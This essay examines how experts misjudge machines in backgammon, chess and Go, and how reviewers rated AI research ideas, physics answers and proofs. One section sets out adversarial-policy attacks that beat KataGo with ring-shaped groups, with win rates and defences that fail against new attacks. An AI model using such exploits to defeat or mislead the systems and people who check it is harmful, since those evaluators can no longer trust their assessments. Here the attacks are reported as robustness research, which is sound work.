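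Tesauro reports that a long rollout put TD-Gammon's play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game, roughly ten times the gaps for the opening rolls. He says most experts accepted the result, and many began to value the more advanced point more highly. As far as Tesauro's account shows, the commentators never compared the two plays. He writes that it is hard to imagine a good human player doing anything other than what Sylvester did. The chess players who stopped at a familiar checkmate are a similar case. A second or third commentator with the same training would probably have missed TD-Gammon's play too.

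However, TD-Gammon also played the games in the rollout that vindicated it. Its strength is a reason to take the result seriously, but a stronger, separately built program would be a better check.

### Chess: two bishops against a knight

Chess experts were indisputably wrong about one ending, in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight with nothing else on the board. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position in which the knight stands one square diagonally in from a corner, with its king beside it. The bishops seem unable to drive them out, and chess writers treated the position as a draw for more than a century.

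Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, computed a tablebase for the whole ending in 1983. It showed that the bishops win from almost every position, including the one that Kling and Horwitz had called a draw. With best play by both sides, winning the knight or giving checkmate takes up to 66 moves. The attacker has to force the defender out of the corner, then stop the king and knight from setting up the same defence in another.

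The tablebase covers every possible position in this ending, so its verdict doesn't depend on how well the machine plays, and there is no overlooked defence left to find. Other programmers have since recomputed the ending, and anyone can look up a position in free online tables. An expert who still believed the ending was a draw would have to find an error in the calculation.

The old verdict was more reasonable than this suggests, because "draw" can mean three things. The verdict was false for perfect play without a move limit. But under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some of these wins take longer than that. The international chess federation extended the limit for a few such endings in the 1980s, then went back to 50. The verdict was also often right as a prediction about games between people, since nobody knew how to win.

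In *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), John Roycroft, an English expert on endgame studies, described his attempt to find out whether a person could learn the win from the database. Unlike the grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment, he was learning from a source that was always right, and he had far more time to study. Even so, he could follow the database's winning lines but could not turn them into a method that would reliably beat its defence.

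One person's failure doesn't prove that the ending is beyond human ability. The lessons were also poorly suited to a human student. A tablebase gives the value of each position and the number of moves left, but no plans. Its attacking lines are the shortest possible, even where a longer one might be much easier to remember. Its defence holds out as long as possible, which a human opponent would rarely manage. A programmer could instead search for a winning method with as few rules as possible and accept that it takes more moves.

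Roycroft's result shows that knowing which moves win is different from being able to explain why, though commentary tends to treat the two as one ability. He was an expert on this part of chess and knew with certainty which moves won, but he still couldn't explain why in usable form. An expert's failure to explain a machine's move is therefore poor evidence that the move is bad. Asking what the machine "understands" can also be misleading, because Thompson's tablebase contains a list of results and no general idea of how to win.

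### Go: move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Many experts expected Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, to beat AlphaGo in March 2016, but he lost the first game. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported before the match that experts thought Lee might win even though AlphaGo had already defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

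In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit at move 37, counting both players' moves. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, but Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Players were conventionally taught that this was too generous, because it lets the opponent take a larger territory along the side.

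The reactions changed quickly, and people often quote them out of order.

- **Within minutes.** One of the two English-language commentators called it "a very strange move", and the other said he had thought it was a mistake, according to a *Wired* report quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald. The first was apparently Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, and the second Chris Garlock, an editor. Neither could say whether the move was good. Lee left the room for a while and took nearly 15 minutes to reply.
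- **During the game.** Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since his defeat, also found the move odd at first. Then he began to call it beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it.
- **After AlphaGo had won.** Redmond praised "a beautiful, innovative game", as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records.
- **The next day.** Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move had taken him by surprise. But he had thought Lee had a good chance of winning until the middle of the game, and he put AlphaGo's advantage down to later play, including a few slack moves by Lee.
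- **Three years later.** In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called it "the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game". Fan Hui wrote that no experienced human would ever have played it.

Fan Hui's change of mind deserves some credit because he began to admire the move before anyone knew who would win, but he had worked with the team and was not a neutral judge. Redmond's praise came after the result and could have been influenced by it. His account the next day is the most careful of the five because he kept his surprise at the move separate from the reasons Lee lost.

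### What "1 in 10,000" means

Google put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This was an estimate based on AlphaGo's data, not the result of showing the position to 10,000 players. People often misquote it as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, or say that only one player in 10,000 could have found it.

Redmond may have contributed to the confusion. The day after the game, he described the figure as the "possibility of playing that move" and said that the move had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search until the program's analysis promoted it. His description is understandable, because AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves and used those predictions to decide where to search, so a move that looked unlikely for a human could start with a low priority. But once the search had examined the move and rated it highly, the chance that AlphaGo would play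 it was much higher than 1 in 10,000.

The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. A player choosing at random among the 325 empty points on the board would have played move 37 about 30 times as often as a human was predicted to. Most moves that humans avoid this strongly are terrible.

People can still play moves with a probability that low fairly often. If 100 of the legal moves in a typical position each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human will play one of them about once every hundred turns, or roughly once a game. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Redmond called brilliant and which led to AlphaGo's only defeat. Both players in the match therefore made a good move that the prediction had rated very unlikely.

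### What stronger engines make of move 37

Later engines also rate the move as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same shoulder hit. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about a quarter. The move is thus an ordinary candidate for a program trained by self-play, even though a program predicting human moves gave it almost no chance, and finding it doesn't require an enormous calculation.

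KataGo's analysis gives much less support to the legend that move 37 decided the game. Its evaluation hardly changes over that move and the next few, it rates some alternatives about as highly, and Lee's reply was its top choice. Commentators at the time also noticed that the game remained open. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft blog post about the match, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, and concludes that the move did not win the game in analytical terms. The move may still have hurt Lee psychologically, and the 15 minutes he spent on his reply added to his shortage of time by the last quarter of the game.

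Viewers could also miss part of the move's value by looking at it alone. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, wrote on the day of the game that it made two of AlphaGo's earlier, equally unconventional moves work. If so, some of the credit belongs to the three moves together, and commentators who ask only why AlphaGo played move 37 are asking too narrow a question.

KataGo's favorable evaluation of move 37 doesn't prove that the move was good. KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors, so it could share some of their errors, and nobody can solve a Go position with so many empty points to check. Even on endgames with known perfect solutions, Husna (2024) found that KataGo had difficulty competing with an exact solver. It is still fairly safe to conclude that move 37 was at least reasonable, because programs stronger than AlphaGo keep choosing it, but it is much less certain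 that it was the single best move.

The match seems to have changed how people reacted to other strange moves. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said that players were reconsidering moves they had thought were bad. In the fifth, AlphaGo made an early move that Redmond said looked like a mistake, but Google's report said it "could have been a creative and effective new move". Before move 37, few people would have made that excuse for a program. A strange move needs checking whether experts dismiss it or excuse it, because the success of move 37 doesn't show that later strange moves are good.

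### How human play changed afterwards

Professional Go players' decisions have improved significantly since superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared, at least by the standards of Go programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports this from a study of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chances of winning compared with the program's own choice. Players also made new moves more often after superhuman programs appeared, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

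The comparison is partly circular. If professionals memorise the openings a program plays most often, a similar program will score their play higher whether or not those openings are better. Looking only at late-game positions that no program's published analysis covers would reduce the circularity, because players have to rely on their own judgment there.

In chess the change came earlier and more gradually. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared moves from more than 24,000 professional games, played between 1890 and 2014, with an engine's choices. Players improved over the whole period, and especially quickly in the 1990s, when home computers and good chess programs became common. The timing suggests that computers helped, but game databases and better training spread in the same years. The data also end before AlphaZero,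 so they can't show how much grandmasters learned from its style.

A match against an engine provides a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz compares in *go lives* to roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Three games are too few to measure the gap between top players and engines precisely, and without similar matches from before AlphaGo we can't tell how much it has narrowed.

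### Why adoption is weaker evidence than a solution

Professionals who adopt a machine's move put their own results at risk, so adoption is better evidence than praise. But they rarely decide independently. Suppose a program's analysis of a close choice has an 80% chance of being right, and 200 professionals copy the move because they trust the analysis. The chance that the move is right is still 80%. The number of adopters would add to the evidence only if some had tested the move in another way.

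Winning with the move usually isn't an adequate test either, as the 200,000 games in the backgammon calculation show. Strong players tend to adopt new ideas first, and they would have won many of their games anyway. A new move can also do well because opponents haven't prepared for it, then lose its advantage once they have studied it.

A survey of expert play with 2-1 would have shown most players choosing the split before the 1970s, the slot in 1980, the split in 1995 and the slot again in 2006. At least two of those majorities were wrong about which play gives the better average result, even though they were made up of the best players in the world. The latest answer itself rests on a gap of 0.0043 points in rollouts by an imperfect program, though later programs agree with it. In the two-bishops ending, grandmasters used to call the Kling and Horwitz position a draw, but the bishops win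 it regardless of expert opinion.

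## When have experts credited a machine with understanding it lacked?

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, reportedly saw deep calculation in a bad move that a programming error had produced. The evidence for this story is weaker than most retellings suggest. A better-documented case comes from Go, where programs far stronger than any human turned out to misjudge positions that amateurs can read.

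### Deep Blue's 44th move

Kasparov played a six-game match in New York against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Near the end of the first game, he was a point behind by the usual count of the pieces' values, but he was winning because two of his pawns stood side by side, two squares from promotion. On move 44 Deep Blue could have given check with a rook (44...Rf5+). Instead it moved that rook to the far end of the board (44...Rd1), where it did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them and Deep Blue's team resigned.

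The check would have lost too, but much more slowly. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn, in which one line runs to move 58 with Black still giving checks. A program that calculates that every move loses normally picks the one that lasts longest, so it was strange for Deep Blue to choose a faster loss.

Kasparov is usually said to have concluded that Deep Blue had searched far enough ahead to find that the check was hopeless. The American statistician Nate Silver made this explanation famous in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. In the documentary that Friedel describes, Silver calls the move "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". The explanation had some basis. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the machine usually searched six to eight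 moves ahead for each side, but sometimes 20 or more. However, even perfect foresight would explain only why Deep Blue rejected the check, not why it chose a move that lost immediately.

Campbell gave the real explanation to the radio producer Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch at the last second to a random one. Another of the designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had published this explanation in *Behind Deep Blue* ten years before press reports such as Finley (2012) presented it as a revelation from Silver's book. The forum user BB+ quotes Hsu's passage in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. According to Hsu, Deep Blue had intended to play the rook check, and the same bug had already made a related program, Deep Blue Jr, lose a pawn in a training match.

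The bug therefore created an accidental test by mixing a random move in with real ones. If Silver is right, Kasparov, the best player in the world, took the random move for a product of deep thought. But this was one move and one judge, and it isn't certain that he saw it that way.

### What Kasparov is known to have thought

Writers most often quote the line that Kasparov concluded "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". Finley prints it as Campbell's words, but Boyd (2015) and *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, both attribute it to Silver, which makes it Silver's inference about what Kasparov was thinking. Campbell was more careful, telling Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue", as quoted by Coldewey in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*. Campbell told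 Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He called the rest his theory and said that only Kasparov could confirm it.

Kasparov denied that the move affected his later play. He authorised Mig Greengard, his aide for 14 years, to tell Foo that the idea was ridiculous. His denial isn't conclusive, because people often deny influences that experiments show to be real, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment did, and a champion may not want to admit that a bug unsettled him. The bug is well documented, but the account of the puzzled night of analysis is second-hand, and the claim that the bug made Kasparov lose the next game is speculation that he rejects.

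Many retellings also confuse the move the bug produced with one from the second game. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who in 2001 praised "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", as if he were describing the bug's move. Seirawan was very unlikely to mean that move, because Deep Blue was a point ahead in material at most, its position was lost, and the move ended the game. Finley admits that the move comes at the end of the first game or the start of the second, "depending on who's telling the story". TIME suggests that the move Kasparov thought too human for a machine may have been the glitch.

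Seirawan's words fit the second game much better. Deep Blue had the better position and could have won two pawns by invading with its queen on move 36. Nunn points out that this would have given Kasparov considerable counterplay, and that most programs of the time would have taken the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved its bishop to e4, blocking the pawn advance that was Kasparov's only active plan. Kasparov's comment probably refers to this game too. In Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), he describes the machine refusing a short-term advantage and "showing a very human sense of danger".

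He may have been partly right about that, because Deep Blue contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Campbell told Scientific American that the machine learning of the time was too primitive to help much. Grandmasters, Joel Benjamin in particular, chose openings for the program and played against it to find weaknesses, which the team then tried to correct. Between the 1996 and 1997 matches, the designers added more chess patterns to its chips and gave them values. If one of those values made Deep Blue decline the pawns, a programmer had given it a human sense of danger. But Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, so it may instead have calculated that taking the pawns was worse. Nunn raised both possibilities in 1997 and did not choose between them. Switching off the relevant values and rerunning the position would have helped settle the question, but IBM retired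 the machine after the match.

### The draw Kasparov missed

Kasparov's most damaging misjudgment of Deep Blue seems to have come at the end of that second game. On move 44 the machine moved its king to the wrong square, and Kasparov resigned a move later. The next morning his friends told him he could have drawn by bringing his queen to e3 and checking the white king endlessly. Nunn agrees in his notes, and gives a different king move that would have kept the win for Deep Blue.

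According to Greengard, Kasparov did not look for the draw because he assumed that the computer would never have allowed it. He would have thought a human opponent might have made a mistake, but after the moves that had impressed him, "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". If this is correct, Deep Blue's good moves led him to overrate it, and the bug is not needed to explain his resignation. He gained nothing by resigning, so even a small chance that Deep Blue had made a mistake was a good reason to play on for a few moves.

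Greengard was speaking years later on his employer's behalf, and other writers tell the story differently. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* also says Kasparov never recovered from the second game, but a chess column in The Independent says the fifth broke his spirit. Foo describes the rest of the match as a landslide, but Kasparov drew three games in a row before losing the last one. Writers have placed the decisive blow in three different games, as one would expect if they knew he had lost and looked back for the moment it happened.

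### Go programs and circular groups

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and judging which groups are alive is one of the first things a beginner learns. Amateurs and professionals had been using KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, and had good reasons to think it could tell which groups were alive. It was far stronger than they were, and part of its network predicts which player will own each point of the board, which is hard to do without judging which groups will survive.

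In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with older versions, then the newest one, then the newest one with more and more search. It learned only from its own moves in these games, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

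The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

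| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The top two rows are for KataGo with the passing trick blocked, and the others are for KataGo as released. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches more than about 128 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search helps, but in five board positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

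The adversary plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround the ring on move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

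Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other top programs. Pelrine's is one of the clearest cases of a person learning a strategy from a machine, because Pelrine could describe the idea in a few sentences and use it reliably. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment often could not say what they had learned.

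### What KataGo's network was responding to

KataGo's losses in these games show that it misjudged the rings, but the cause might have been something else, such as the crowded boards that the adversary tends to create. Wang and colleagues tested this by making very small changes to positions. In one position, they changed the colour of a single stone. This broke the ring but changed the score by only a point and didn't affect the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the new position very differently. This is better evidence than the match results because it shows that the network's evaluations depended on whether the stones formed a ring, even though that hardly mattered to the position.

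A few channels in a late layer of KataGo's network behaved very differently when the ring of stones was complete. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in much the same places. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that Go programs "fail to represent" circular shapes. That may be a little too strong, since these channels do react to them, though the reaction could just be part of how the network reaches its wrong evaluation.

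David Wu, who develops KataGo, suggested that its type of network caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, and it might have learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, so convolution can't be the whole cause. They now suspect self-play. A program that misjudges rings and plays only against itself has an opponent that misjudges them too, so it seldom loses a game because of the error.

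### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the new versions soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these versions. They also tried their own defence, alternately training an attacker and KataGo for nine rounds.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Won by a new attacker |
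|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from a new attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture them, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from doing so. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a ring attack also worked against this version, winning 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions and 27% when it searched 65,536.

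Each defence worked well against attacks that KataGo had seen and much less well against new ones. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in their size, their location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these changes have little effect on how hard a human finds the defence.

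This is the best evidence that KataGo lacked the human idea of a living group. A novice who has been told about the rings can defend against all of them, while KataGo, after training on many examples, still lost to slightly different ones. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the concept, apart from one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have so many errors that attackers can always find another. The results don't fit either neatly. Most successful attacks used rings, which suggests one deep flaw, but the trick with the two stones did not involve rings. Nobody seems to have published a more recent test of these defences, so it is unclear how vulnerable the 2026 versions are.

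### AlphaGo's fifth game

Early in its fifth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, apparently move 48, that looked like a mistake to Michael Redmond. He compared it to a mistake AlphaGo had made in the fourth game, which it lost. Google described the move as possibly creative after AlphaGo had won the fifth game, which was very close, took 280 moves and left Lee deep into overtime.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had been less generous during the game. He wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on because it did not know a standard tactical trick. He was apparently talking about the same part of the game. His remark deserves more weight than Google's because he made it before anyone knew the result and it was unflattering to his own program. Google did not defend AlphaGo's error on move 79 of the fourth game this way in its report.

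A later engine could largely settle this by comparing AlphaGo's chances of winning before and after move 48, as KataGo did for move 37, but there doesn't seem to be a well-known analysis of move 48. If the move lost much of AlphaGo's advantage, Redmond's first impression was right, even though AlphaGo went on to win.

### From good results to human reasons

People who trusted KataGo's judgment of groups, excused move 48 or assumed that Deep Blue would never allow a draw were relying on the machine's record. A strong record is good evidence that the next move will be good, but much weaker evidence that the machine has a particular concept, because a shortcut that gives the right answer in ordinary positions produces almost the same record.

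Suppose a program uses a shortcut that fails only in one type of position, and that position decides one ordinary game in 10,000. Someone who studies 1,000 of its ordinary games has about a 90% chance of never seeing the shortcut fail (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A program with the real concept would never fail this way, so 1,000 games without a failure barely distinguish the two. An opponent who knows about the position can aim for it in every game. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues say that ring-shaped groups are normally very rare and that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited them in KataGo's first three years.

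However, the commentators have a good defense. When KataGo ignores a threat to one of its groups and a commentator says "it knows that group is alive", the group is nearly always alive, and the commentator usually predicts correctly what KataGo does next. For anyone watching ordinary games rather than trying to attack the program, it would be hard to find a better way to predict its play than to assume it understands the position. Probes have also found information about many human concepts inside AlphaZero, so the assumption is sometimes true of the network as well as useful.

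People have blind spots too, but these examples were easier to correct than KataGo's. The chess masters who overlooked a three-move checkmate because they had noticed a familiar one all found the shorter mate once the familiar one was gone. Telling a Go player about the rings is enough to fix the problem, whereas KataGo kept losing to new ones after a great deal of training. That difference is a reason to describe the masters' failure as a lapse and KataGo's as a gap in what it had learned.

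I think the reply is right about ordinary play, and it suggests how a commentator should word the claim. KataGo's results support the claim that it judges groups correctly in the kinds of position that come up when strong players try to play well. The broader claim, "KataGo understands life and death", also covers rings, and it was false. An expert who wants to make the broader claim should name some unusual positions that the program would judge correctly if the claim were true. A Go teacher asked to do this in 2021 might well have thought of a ring of stones, and KataGo's evaluation of that one position could have revealed the error.

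## How well do experts judge AI work outside games?

A Go player who wrongly trusts KataGo's evaluation of a ring of stones may discover the mistake an hour later, when the ring is captured. Experts who praise or dismiss AI work in science usually wait much longer to find out whether they were right, and many never do. In a few cases, however, someone later ran the experiment, redid the calculation or found a counterexample, so we can compare the experts' judgment with the result.

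### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well researchers can judge an idea from its description. In an earlier study, they had asked specialists in language technology to rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written each one. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. The specialists rated the AI's ideas higher than the people's.

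Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 researchers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
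|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI's ideas started 1.17 points ahead of the human ones and finished 0.66 behind. On the form that reviewers used after the experiments, a 6 means that a method noticeably beats existing ones on some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means that it is mostly no better. So the first raters seem to have expected modest improvements from the AI's ideas, and the typical result was worse than mixed.

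Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and found that the papers followed the original ideas about equally closely. The people working on the AI's ideas spent fewer hours (94 against 113) but said they knew their topics slightly better.

The human ideas ended with higher scores than the AI's on every measure, but the study doesn't establish that they were better. None of the differences is significant if each idea counts once. Most are significant if each review counts separately, but that exaggerates the evidence because the four or five reviews of one project are not independent. The evidence is stronger that raters overestimated the AI's ideas more than the human ones. Newer models are also much more capable than the one tested, so the study is better evidence about the raters than about what AI can do now.

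The first ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the 95% ranges are wide (about −0.48 to 0.32 and −0.32 to 0.57), so the raters may have had some foresight. Inconsistent ratings would also weaken the measured correlation. If the average scores had a reliability of 0.5 both times, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.3. But someone choosing which idea to fund has only those inconsistent ratings to go on.

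Some raters judged how good an idea would be if it worked, without predicting whether it would. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. A failed experiment doesn't contradict a high score from this rater. Si and colleagues' comparison therefore reflects both how badly raters predicted results and how often they didn't try to predict them.

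Raters also gave credit for plans that were too expensive to carry out as written. One AI idea promised a study with native speakers of several languages, which a rater said could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the missing human evaluation. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six, scores still dropped significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. Another AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist.

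The final scores are still people's ratings, but the reviewers saw experimental results, so they had to guess much less about whether a method works. A stricter check would skip the reviewers and count how often each method beat the best existing one.

The later results fit a model that had learned what promising proposals sound like at least as well as one that had learned what makes research succeed. Someone who read the AI's proposals in the first study could have concluded that it had learned what makes research succeed.

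### When the experts' answers were wrong

In theoretical physics, experts marked correct AI answers as wrong because their own solutions contained mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. Most specialists adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, and others used unpublished notes. The problems required known techniques rather than a new theory, and a world expert would typically need a day or less to solve one. Chandra and colleagues converted symbolic answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that a computer could check them against the experts' answers.

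Chandra and colleagues tested five AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a programming environment. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could also search the web. At first it seemed to have solved fewer, because its answers to several of those 49 disagreed with the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues checked these cases with the experts, who found subtle errors in their own work. The experts' corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's answers.

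The only problem Astra really got wrong was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the question's terms. So most of Astra's apparent mistakes were the experts' own. Anyone who trusted the first marking would have concluded that Astra couldn't do calculations it had done correctly.

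Agreement on such a number is strong evidence that it is right, because two solvers who make different mistakes will rarely reach the same answer. But the check was not fully independent. The experts went back to their solutions because Astra had disagreed with them, and some had originally used AI tools to solve the problems. If an expert and Astra had both used the same misprinted formula, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had reason to recheck them. A second specialist could estimate how often this happens by solving a random sample of the problems on which the experts and Astra agreed.

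Experts are much better at spotting cruder errors. Two of the weaker agents, given a problem about black holes in four dimensions, copied formulas unchanged from a paper about the five-dimensional case. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. As agents improve, fewer of their errors will be crude, so experts may become worse at judging them.

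Chandra and colleagues also found evidence of memorisation without asking anyone to interpret the agents' solutions. When they repeated the test with web search switched off, Astra still solved 46 problems. One problem uses notation that a person could not understand without reading a particular paper. An agent might sometimes rederive a formula, but it can't derive another author's choice of notation. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A physicist who read only the finished solutions would have found it hard to tell whether an agent had remembered a result or derived it.

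### Proofs that experts believed too soon

A mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so experts ought to judge AI proofs well. *First Proof* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which a group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten research questions whose answers they had encrypted and not published. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American.

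One of these verdicts lasted less than a week. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said the company had thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct but, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, now believed it was wrong. Experts also questioned several other teams' solutions that had looked credible at first.

OpenAI had consulted experts before it posted the proofs, and for some problems its staff had picked the best of a few attempts. The wrong proofs that survive this kind of selection are the ones whose errors the judges cannot see. To use invented numbers, suppose that one attempt in five is correct, and that a judge accepts every correct proof and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the judge would accept 20 correct proofs and 16 wrong ones, so even this fairly careful judge would be wrong about 44%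 of the proofs they accepted.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test that the organisers held in June. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and received 39 solutions. Two or three specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The editors passed 17 solutions as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed.

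Some of the rejected proofs would have fooled a less specialised reader. One solution to a problem about random processes cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions, and those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. Another solution quoted a theorem practically the same as the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

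The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. This could easily mislead someone used to human proofs, because an author who takes care over small steps has often taken care over the large ones. A cue that works for human authors may not work for a language model, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition may not hold here. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the resulting confusion in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, saying that a reader is tempted to think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

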